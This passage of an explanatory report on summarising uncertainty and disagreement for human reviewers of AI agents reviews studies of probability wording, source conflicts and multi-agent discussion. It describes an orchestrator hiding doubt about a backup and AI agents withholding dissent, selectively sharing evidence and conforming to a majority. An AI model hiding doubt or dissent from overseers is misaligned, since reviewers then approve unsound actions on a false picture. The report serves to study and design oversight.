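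### Words with fixed meanings

People often prefer words such as "unlikely" to numbers, but they disagree about what the words mean. Two organizations have dealt with this by publishing fixed scales. US Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for American intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has guidance for the scientists who write its reports. These are their main terms:

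| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

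The scales conflict in places. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist.

Neither scale suits approval requests very well, because the risks that matter there are usually small. With a threshold of 9.1%, a reviewer should approve an action with a 6% risk and hold one with a 15% risk, but both are "very unlikely" under Directive 203. At the clinics, where the threshold was about 0.1%, the directive's lowest range starts at about ten times the threshold. A designer who uses words for risk should put the boundaries between them where the reviewer's choice changes.

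Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. If readers of approval requests make the same mistake, they will overestimate small risks described only in words and hold too many harmless actions.

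Both organizations also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that damage is unlikely" is easier to misread than "Damage is unlikely (about 6%). This estimate is based on 340 past updates", which also lets readers judge the evidence.

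### Letting a model choose the words

If a language model writes the summary, it may also translate the numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave the models simulated forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities like those a flood model might produce. For each forecast, the language model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A score near 1 meant that the model's phrases rose and fell with the numbers and covered the whole scale.

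GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. Most of the models were small, and only three scored 0.70 or more on likelihood. For certainty, the models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Stating the key figures in the prompt didn't improve the scores, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

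The certainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even the most uncertain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might have called all of them fairly certain. The score penalizes anyone who doesn't use the full range of phrases. With a different measure of certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57.

Once an organization has fixed its scale, designers can avoid the problem by having ordinary software look up the right word every time and letting the model write the rest of the sentence.

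### Numbers, ranges, frequencies and graphics

Numbers are precise, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people less comfortable with statistics often misread them, and that even doctors struggle with risk estimates. A number can also look more exact than the evidence behind it. Twenty damaging updates are too few to justify writing "6.2%", and "about 6%" is enough unless the threshold is very close.

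A range shows how much an estimate could vary, but readers may assume that every value in it is equally likely. The summary should state what the range covers, and if the range has a known cause, as with the two operating systems, naming the cause is better than giving the range alone.

Frequencies help most when a reader has to combine several figures. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, and a checker flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and the checker flags 8 of those along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. So 8 of the 107 flagged actions are harmful, or about 7.5%, although many people would guess that a flagged action is probably harmful. A reviewer with a 9.1% threshold should therefore approve. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, found that people solved problems like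 this about 46% of the time with frequencies and 16% with percentages. In a request, it is better still to do the calculation for the reviewer and show the result.

A graphic is worth the space when the reviewer must choose an amount or a time, since a single probability isn't enough to make that choice. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), people decided when to leave for a bus. One display showed 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. People who saw it earned 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted time. A manager choosing how long to allow for a database migration has a similar problem. When the reviewer only has to approve or hold, a dot display would mostly take space from other information.

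### Hiding doubt to gain trust

Showing uncertainty can make people trust a system less, but the effect is often small. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people and found only a slight loss of trust, mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words. Losing some trust can also be useful. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, cite an experiment in which an AI system's use of phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people rely on it less when it was wrong and judge answers more accurately.

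Do and Geyer's study seems to support hiding doubt. They showed 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Each participant saw one of five versions. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was true and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was, from 1 to 5.

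| Version | Trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the system significantly more when it removed or blurred the false parts than in any other version. They also judged statements better than people who saw the false parts highlighted, but their judgments did not differ significantly from those of people who saw unmarked text.

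Human fact-checkers had already labeled every fact, so the researchers knew what was false. Hiding it made the biographies more accurate, and people were right to trust them more. A working system can only estimate what is false, so it would sometimes hide things that are true. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions where human oversight is essential.

Removing a false date improves a biography, but the doubt about the clinics' backup was a reason to wait, and the records manager needed to see it. The orchestrator's first request used both successful strategies, removing the storage log and describing the failed login vaguely. She would probably have rated that request as more trustworthy than the one in which the orchestrator told her the backup might be empty.

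A team that measures success by trust will therefore tend to favor designs that hide doubt, even when this leads to worse decisions. Readers may not mind missing content enough to offset this tendency. Participants who saw the shortened biographies, with "[..]" marking each cut, didn't rate them as significantly less complete. It is safer to judge a design by how often people approve sound actions and stop unsound ones, and to count a rise in trust as an improvement only if those decisions improve too.

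### The gist or the details

A designer also has to choose between giving the main point and giving the exact details. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared the two in a preliminary and a main experiment, each with 54 people. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and then chose between the options. An AI assistant could summarize the notes either as a gist, which gave the overall meaning, or verbatim, which kept the details. A control condition had no assistant. In the main experiment, participants lost points for each new fact they uncovered, so they had to decide when they knew enough.

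People chose the better option more often with the assistant than without it, especially when important facts appeared in no predictable order. They were about equally accurate overall with gist and verbatim summaries, but did relatively better with the gist in that condition. The gist also made them more confident in the information, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. This is not clearly an advantage for a reviewer, because overall accuracy did not rise with confidence.

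The paper suggests that a gist helps people stop searching at the right time, but the evidence is weak. In the main experiment, 44.4% of people with gist summaries stopped within the best range, compared with 41.7% of those with verbatim summaries, a difference far from significant (p = 0.88). The assistant also summarized only notes that people had written themselves, so they had already seen every fact behind the gist, whereas someone reading an approval request usually hasn't.

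The study is therefore at most a mild reason to begin a request with the gist, and the request should still include the details. The second server's request could begin "Probably safe, but check the operating system first" and give the 1% and 11% on the next line. A reviewer in a hurry would know what to do from the first line, and one who already knows that the server runs the old system could hold the update without checking.

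## Reporting contradictions between sources

A request can give a range when a single figure is uncertain, but a contradiction needs different treatment. One record lists the clinics' backup as full and another lists it as empty, and no source supports a value in between. A designer has to decide how the system will handle such conflicts before a model writes, because models tend to pick one side without mentioning the other.

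### Sorting a conflict before reporting it

Why the sources differ determines what the reviewer needs to read. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about AI systems that answer questions from search results. It sorts conflicts into types and specifies a suitable response to each. The procedure below adapts those types to approval requests. The designer, or an agent following her instructions, asks the questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

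| Question | Kind of conflict | What the summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Could both statements be true, but of different dates, places, groups or definitions? | Different date or scope | Reconcile them and explain how |
| Does anything besides the disagreement itself show that one source is wrong? | Error in one source | Give the correct version and cite the evidence |
| Could more facts settle it? | Incompatible evidence | Show both, with their sources |
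| Would people still disagree if they accepted the same facts? | Different values or aims | Show who wants what, and why |

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle company documents, includes a memo that sets an event for October 28 at 10 a.m. and a website notice that moves it to October 29 at 3 p.m. An answer that repeats only the memo's date gets no credit for recognising the conflict, while one that reports a conflict and gives both dates gets full credit. Listing both dates is better than ignoring the notice, but it leaves the reader to work out which is current, which the summary could easily do. "October 29 at 3 p.m. (moved from October 28)" is more useful, and it also helps anyone who remembers the old date.

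Some contradictions come from an error in one source. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, one web page gives May 30, 2017, as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. Another gives April 4 as the premiere and May 30 as the finale. The first page probably gives the finale date by mistake, so a summary can give April 4 as the release date and cite the second page. Without that explanation, the system would have little basis for choosing between the pages.

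*Incompatible evidence.* *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a paper on tracing summaries back to their sources, uses the example of a drug recall. The manufacturer blamed an impurity in a solvent from an outside supplier, but investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the contamination to the manufacturer's own plant in Ohio. A hospital deciding whether to keep buying the company's other drugs needs both accounts, because a problem at the plant could affect everything made there. The two records of the clinics' backup also belong in this category until someone opens the file and learns which one is wrong.

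People can agree on the facts but disagree about what matters more. Suppose the clinics' data-protection officer wants the old records deleted, to limit the damage from any leak, and the medical director wants to keep them for patients who come back. Both accept that about 600 of the patients are still active. More searching won't settle their disagreement, so the request should name both people, give their reasons, and go to someone with the authority to choose.

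Cattan and colleagues put the last two kinds into one category and ask for a neutral summary of the different views. Separating them helps a reviewer, because she can order a test of the solvent but not of the medical director's priorities.

Sorting conflicts is harder than the table suggests. Search results for when Toyota "first came" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that these dates refer to different events in the company's history. An agent that sorts conflicts from short excerpts will therefore sometimes find contradictions that don't exist. Little is known about how well systems recognise real errors, because only five of the 458 questions in Cattan and colleagues' collection involve misinformation. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same collection and had to plant false statements to get more cases.

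### How a model settles a conflict while writing

When an orchestrator turns several reports into one fluent paragraph, it chooses which statements to keep, how much weight to give them and how to word the result. It does this in one pass and outputs only the finished text, so nobody can inspect the choices. In the recall example, an ordinary AI summary linked the impurity to the solvent supplier and left out the investigators' finding. The cited passage supported the claim about the supplier, so checking the citation would not have revealed the conflict.

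*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two contradictory facts in a longer text and asked models a question about them. In texts of about 1,000 words, almost every answer gave one version and didn't mention the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, which may have discouraged caveats. Without that instruction, the models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority.

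A model may register a conflict between sources without mentioning it in its summary. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models and found that it reflected conflicts in the text, but the summaries favoured whichever source came first. When texts (about three on average) described different things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69% of the measured influence on summaries by Llama 3.1 8B.

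A summary can favor one source even if every claim in it is supported, so checking each claim against the sources won't reveal this bias. On topics with opposing viewpoints, the sources supported 92.5% of the claims in GPT-OSS-20B's summaries. But the model scored 34.5 for uneven use of those sources, where 0 means equal use and 100 means that one source had all the influence. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 29.8. A designer can look for this bias by reversing the order of the agents' reports and generating the summary again. If the conclusion changes, it depended partly on which report came first.

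### Combining positions before writing

One remedy is to settle what the summary will report before a model writes any of it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews:

1. A language model reads each review and scores the critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film (plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success) from 0 for bad to 1 for good. It skips any aspect that the critic doesn't mention.
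2. A program lists every possible overall verdict. Each verdict labels every aspect either good (1) or bad (0), so there are 2⁷ = 128 of them.
3. The program measures how far each verdict is from each critic. If *w*ⱼ is the verdict on aspect *j* and *c*ⱼ is the critic's score, the distance is Σ |*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|.
4. It adds up the distances for all the critics and picks the verdict with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.
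5. A language model turns the verdict on each aspect into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph. It works only from the verdict and doesn't see the reviews.

The paper's formulas come close to a majority vote, although it presents them as an alternative to one. Suppose six critics like the plot and four don't. Calling the plot good adds 4 to the total distance and calling it bad adds 6, so the verdict is "good". A nine-to-one split would give the same verdict. An exact tie is recorded as a score of 0.5, but for every other split, the information that critics disagreed about the plot is lost before the writing starts.

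Aghaebe and colleagues tested the method on 914 films with about 94 short reviews each and compared it with two methods in which the model combines the opinions while writing. In Fusion-of-N, the model gets all the reviews and instructions to merge them into one summary. In QA prompting, it first answers questions about the reviews. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10. The table shows the scores for contrast, which is how clearly a summary expresses disagreement between critics.

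| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Combined before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not tested | 5.13 |

Combining opinions first greatly helped the two Llama models, which often failed to produce a usable summary from the raw reviews. It made little difference to the Qwen models compared with Fusion-of-N, and GPT-5 did worse with it. The small models also had help from a much larger model, which had already extracted the opinions. A fourth condition, which combined the opinions first and then wrote the text with Fusion-of-N, brought no consistent improvement.

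Summaries may also score well for the wrong kind of contrast. The paper prints summaries of one film, *The Words*, from both versions of the method. All of them contrast the film's strengths with its weaknesses, such as good performances with a weak plot, but none mentions that critics disagreed about any single aspect of the film. The authors also read summaries of 50 films and found contested opinions clearer with their method, though they chose films on which the scores differed.

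For oversight, separating deciding from writing is more useful than the merging step. If sources disagree about whether a backup is full or empty, a compromise between their accounts gives the reviewer no useful information. The system can instead build a table with one row for each disputed point, listing each position, who holds it and the evidence for it. The model then writes only from that table, and a person can check its text against the rows.

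### Minority opinions in public consultations

Disagreement can also get lost when a model summarises the opinions of hundreds of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health care. Eighteen models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. A separate model, trained on the judgments of 3,600 other people, estimated how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

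The researchers used software to find the most unusual opinions on each question. Summaries represented these opinions less well than the rest, by an average of 0.036 points. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across all models. When they instead picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001.

A further test put two of the questions to new participants, 1,000 for each, and also asked whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries were worse at representing people who said yes, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people whose opinions were unusual. Some who felt alone in their view had written something common, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. Other participants made a rare argument, such as that tariffs encourage discussion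 of race, without thinking of themselves as a minority.

The bias seems to be real but small. The scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), and the model may be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary. Some gap is also reasonable, since a short summary of 300 opinions should spend more words on the common ones.

That reasoning doesn't apply to an approval request, where a rare statement may settle the decision. Only one of the clinics' agents had looked at the storage log, so its report would probably have looked like an outlier. Adding more sources may not help. In the deliberation study, the average score stopped improving at about 100 opinions.

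### Blocking action on a contested premise

Reporting a contradiction doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, propose that software should enforce a pause. Their system would keep a list of premises, which are the claims that justify an action, and give each one a status:

- *Draft*: someone has assumed it, but nobody has established it.
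- *Contested*: evidence or a person has challenged it.
- *Committed*: the evidence meets a standard that the human expert has set, and the premise doesn't conflict with constraints she has already accepted.
- *Rejected*: it has failed.

The system would block a consequential action unless every premise it depends on had the status "committed". The expert could override the block, but the system would log that she had accepted the risk. A language model could suggest status changes, and separate software would check them against the rules.

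The paper illustrates this with a physics teacher whose student gets 85% on practice drills. She plans to move him on to harder material, on the premise that a good drill score means he understands the subject. Then he can't explain in class why forces are equal and opposite, so the premise becomes contested. The assistant shows her the premise, the evidence against it and a short test that would settle the question. The test shows he can follow the procedure but can't justify it, so she changes how she teaches him.

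At the clinics, the claim "a full backup exists" would be contested, and the claim "no legal hold applies" would still be a draft. Either status would block the deletion. Instead of an "Approve" button, the request could then offer the manager two checks: opening the backup file and searching the southern register.

There appears to be no experimental evidence for the proposal yet. The position paper offers one invented scenario and predicts that such a system would help people reach equally good decisions faster, with fewer mistaken approvals and overrides, and without reopening settled questions. But people could come to click an override button as automatically as an approval button, given how few dangerous commands they caught in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The block also works only for premises on the list, so if nobody had written down that "no online booking" was standing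 in for "no treatment", the software couldn't have contested it. Jain and colleagues leave open how to represent irreconcilable conflicts between people, which include many disputes over values.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

People dropped dissent from summaries long before language models existed. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programs. The CIA released a public version one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two versions.

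The classified text, partly available as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), recorded several dissents. Most agencies believed that Iraq was trying to buy aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that this was compelling evidence of a revived nuclear weapons effort. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets and didn't find a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort.

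| Subject | Classified version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program and tubes | Energy and State dissent, with reasons | No reference to either department's dissent |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | Air Force dissent left out |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
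| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Whether Iraq would attack the US or share weapons with al-Qaeda | Low confidence in the agencies' ability to assess this | Confidence ratings left out |

Where agencies had disagreed, the public version used phrases such as "most analysts believe" and explained a dissent only once. A reader could easily think that only a few individuals had doubts, when whole agencies had objected. Some of those agencies were also the best placed to judge, such as the Air Force agency that rejected the claim about drones, which had the main responsibility for analysing drone technology.

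The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented [the intelligence agencies'] judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut "we judge" and "we assess" only for style, because the paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. If that is true, an ordinary style rule made several judgments read as facts. Instructing a model to "avoid the first person" could do the same. The public version also added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the US homeland, and the officials responsible for the document couldn't explain who had inserted the words.

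The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous, but the Carnegie Endowment found exceptions. For example, the public version left out a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. The public version also wasn't purely a summary of the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft of it from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate.

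Even a perfect summary of the classified estimate would have misled readers, though less than the public version did. The estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which nobody found after the invasion. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Restoring the caveats to the public version would have corrected its account of what the agencies believed, but not the agencies' own mistakes.

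### Avoiding false balance

Showing every dispute can also mislead people. If requests use "sources disagree" both for an even split and for one careless web page that contradicts an official register, a reviewer may give the web page far too much weight. She may also stop reading such warnings if most of them are trivial.

Some summary metrics would encourage this. Yang and colleagues' score is best when a summary uses every source equally. They apply it only to tasks where they consider all the sources equally valid, but a designer who used it on the *Prison Break* dates would reward a summary for repeating the error. Aghaebe and colleagues' scoring is safer in this respect because it penalises summaries that exaggerate a minority view as well as those that imply a false consensus.

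The sorting procedure removes many disputes before they reach the reviewer, since different dates and known errors need only a short note. For the rest, the summary should weigh the evidence and report how it did so. Suppose the dashboard and the storage log have disagreed 50 times before, and the dashboard was right in 49 of them. The request could read:

> The backup is probably complete. The dashboard lists a full copy, but the storage log lists an empty file. The dashboard was right in 49 of their last 50 conflicts, though nobody has opened the file this time.

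This shows the weaker record without treating it as equal to the stronger one. The weaker record belongs in the request because an empty backup would make the loss of active patients' records permanent. Given this record, the chance of that is about 2%, twenty times the clinics' threshold of 0.1%.

When sources conflict, the summary should give the reason for trusting one side, such as a track record, a direct observation or relevant expertise. The number of sources on each side is not enough, because five web pages may all have copied the same mistake. The drill-down should keep the evidence for the other side. Without both the reason and this evidence, the overseer can't check how the model resolved the conflict.

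Two sentences could have summarized the 2002 disagreement over Iraq's aluminum tubes: "Most agencies think the tubes are for centrifuges. Technical experts at the Department of Energy think they are poorly suited to that." A member of Congress who read this would at least have known which experts to call.

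## Reporting disagreement between AI agents

The agencies that disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes put their dissents in writing, but disagreement between AI agents may disappear before the orchestrator starts to write. Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake, and agents that see each other's answers tend to move toward the majority. The orchestrator may then settle any remaining dispute by counting votes, without rechecking the evidence. The result is a false consensus, in which the reported agreement doesn't reflect independent judgments.

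### An audit of medical agents

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied six systems that imitate a panel of doctors. In a typical system, several agents answer a medical question in roles such as radiologist or surgeon, and another agent combines their answers. The agents may then review the result and go through further rounds. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

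The researchers had GPT-5.2 look for errors in 720 records of such discussions, and two clinical experts sorted the errors it found into ten kinds of failure. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, then checked for these failures while the systems worked. The test used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six collections, three of which included medical images. Each system answered the questions with four models, for a total of 14,400 cases.

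| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports a finding that isn't in the text or image | 16.6% |
| | An agent ignores the image or the question | 4.6% |
| Discussion | An agent repeats its first view without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| | An agent contributes no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| | An agent's role doesn't suit the question | 22.7% |
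| | Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Final answer | The system relies on an agent's title instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| | The system changes its answer between rounds without new evidence | 18.5% |
| | The system treats incompatible reasons as agreement | 5.5% |
| | The system overrules a correct minority | 5.1% |

A case counts if the failure happens at least once, which helps explain the 98.4%. The rates for unsuitable roles and changed answers cover only cases where those failures were possible. All the figures are approximate. When medical experts reviewed 400 of Gemini's judgments, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures it had missed in the other 200.

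In one case, a team of AI agents recorded the right answer and then discarded it. The question was whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The radiology agent correctly said they were enlarged, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents said they were normal. The agent combining the answers noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant. It still chose "normal" because two of the three agents had, and it didn't check the scan again.

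Always following the specialist wouldn't solve this. On a pelvic CT scan, the combining agent sided with the agent labeled "Radiology" against two others. Zhu and colleagues count that as a failure too, because the system relied on the label instead of the image.

The denominator of the 5.1% rate for overruled minorities includes cases in which nobody disagreed, so a correct minority must be overruled more often than that. The rate was about 4% when a system first combined its agents' answers and 17–19% in later rounds. Some of the rise probably comes from selection, because several systems start another round only if the agents still disagree.

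### When every agent is wrong

Reporting disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the agents share. On one question about cirrhosis and an enlarged spleen, all three specialist agents relied on the same association between cirrhosis, hepatitis B and liver cancer, and gave the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues' audit did not count this as an overruled minority because no agent disagreed.

Another unanimous error suggests that a summary could instead show the assumption behind the agents' agreement. A baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting on baby food. The pediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar found in milk, because they assumed that baby food had introduced lactose. But the baby had tolerated feeding since birth. The correct diagnosis was an inability to process fructose.

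When AI agents agree, a summary should give the main assumption behind their answer. "All three specialists agree on galactosemia" gives a doctor nothing to check. If the summary added "because baby food introduced lactose", she might well notice that milk contains lactose too. This works only if the reader knows enough to question the assumption, so important decisions also need a check against the original evidence, preferably by a person or a different model.

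Agents can also agree on an answer for conflicting reasons. Three specialist agents picked the same group of lymph nodes as lying outside the region of an esophageal cancer, but they used incompatible rules to define that region. The agent that combined their answers dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology, and the answer was wrong. Reporting only a three-to-zero vote would have hidden the conflict, which was the only sign of a problem.

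### Agents that don't state their dissent

Agents may start a discussion with different answers and then stop stating them. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, using teams of five agents on an imaginary hiring panel. The stronger of the two candidates is the one with more favorable findings overall. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary agent also has private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its findings favor the weaker candidate four to three. Up to three better-informed agents have enough private notes to tell which candidate is stronger.

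If no agent is better informed than the others, all five independently choose the weaker candidate, even though their combined notes favor the stronger one by 11 to 8. So even a unanimous, independent vote can be wrong when each agent has seen only part of the evidence.

The agents discuss the candidates for three rounds. In each round, an agent makes a public recommendation and can share one note. The researchers also ask for its private answer in a separate call that no other agent sees. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its last private answer was different.

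The paper includes a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win over a team that is almost entirely wrong. Let *a* be the chance that an agent that goes along with the majority also adopts its answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which agents that see disagreement move from wrong answers to right ones. In each round, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

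The minority grows if this is above 1, which means that

*c* < γ/(γ + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% a round when the withholding rate is 40% and shrinks by 17% a round when it is 70%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models under three instructions. Agents withheld least when told to "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else" and most when told to value agreement. The further a team's withholding rate was above its limit, the less the team gained from discussion. This pattern also appeared on two of three other tasks.

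They then overrode four models' public answers to test whether withholding was the cause. Forcing agents to state the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Publishing their private answers increased the gain for only one model, GPT-4o mini. For the other three, the private answers already matched the public ones.

So asking an agent for its private opinion after a discussion may reveal nothing, because that opinion may have changed too. The "withholding" measure is also broad because it includes agents that changed their private answer in the same round, perhaps because of new evidence. A system can avoid both problems by recording each agent's answer before the discussion starts.

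The summary should also record what each agent read. Models that reason before answering tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the right one. A summary based only on the discussion would miss the withheld notes.

### Consensus from hints

Agents can be swayed even without seeing a vote. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents 480 workplace decisions. For each decision, the agents could proceed, block or ask for a review. In one, a bank client wants to move $5 million through several new, anonymous digital wallets and gives a vague explanation, so the right choice is to ask for a review.

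Each agent decided first alone, then after reading scripted comments that implied the group favored a particular wrong answer but didn't mention any votes. In a third condition, it also saw what the other agents had decided alone. The table below covers five of the nine models. Its last column shows how often at least three of the four agents were right alone but at most one was right after the comments.

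| Model | Right alone | Right after hints | Right after seeing private decisions | Group went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 78.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 47.3% |

The agents were also poor at guessing what the others had decided. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the majority's private decision wrong 77% of the time. Neutral comments did much less harm with most models, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

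Because the researchers wrote the comments to mislead, these rates don't show how often agents would mislead each other in ordinary work. Agents may have recovered by correcting a false idea of what the others thought, or by simply following the recorded decisions, most of which were right. Either way, the decisions that agents made alone were worth keeping.

### Reading a model's internal state

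If agents don't state their dissent, a reviewer might be able to find it inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tests this with questions that have an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. After an agent answers correctly, three scripted agents give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. If the agent switches to Rome, the researchers look in its internal activity for "Spain", which nobody has mentioned.

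The test used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates the words a model is close to producing. The score is how often the unstated link ranks among the top 100 of more than 128,000 possible tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated entity. The researchers also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in | Score of agents that gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
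|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

An agent can therefore repeat the majority's answer while its model still represents a fact that leads to a different answer. Ni and Zou avoid calling this representation a belief.

The method isn't ready for reviewers to use. It requires someone to know which word to look for, and the tests covered only facts that the model already knew, which were 3–9% of the collection. A low score also doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded. When the researchers ordered agents to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others, although no persuasion had taken place. Internal readings didn't improve the vote either. When agents debated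 freely, the most common stated answer in the first round was right 71–81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69–79% for the answer favored by the internal readings.

Recording an agent's first answer takes less effort and works with any model, including the many commercial ones whose internal activity customers can't see. It is less clear whether the agent should see that answer again during the discussion, because hiding it made Qwen3.5-4B give in far more often and Llama less often. Designers would have to test this on their own systems.

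### Why five agreeing agents are not five opinions

Suppose *n* agents each estimate how many of the clinics' patients are still active. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*

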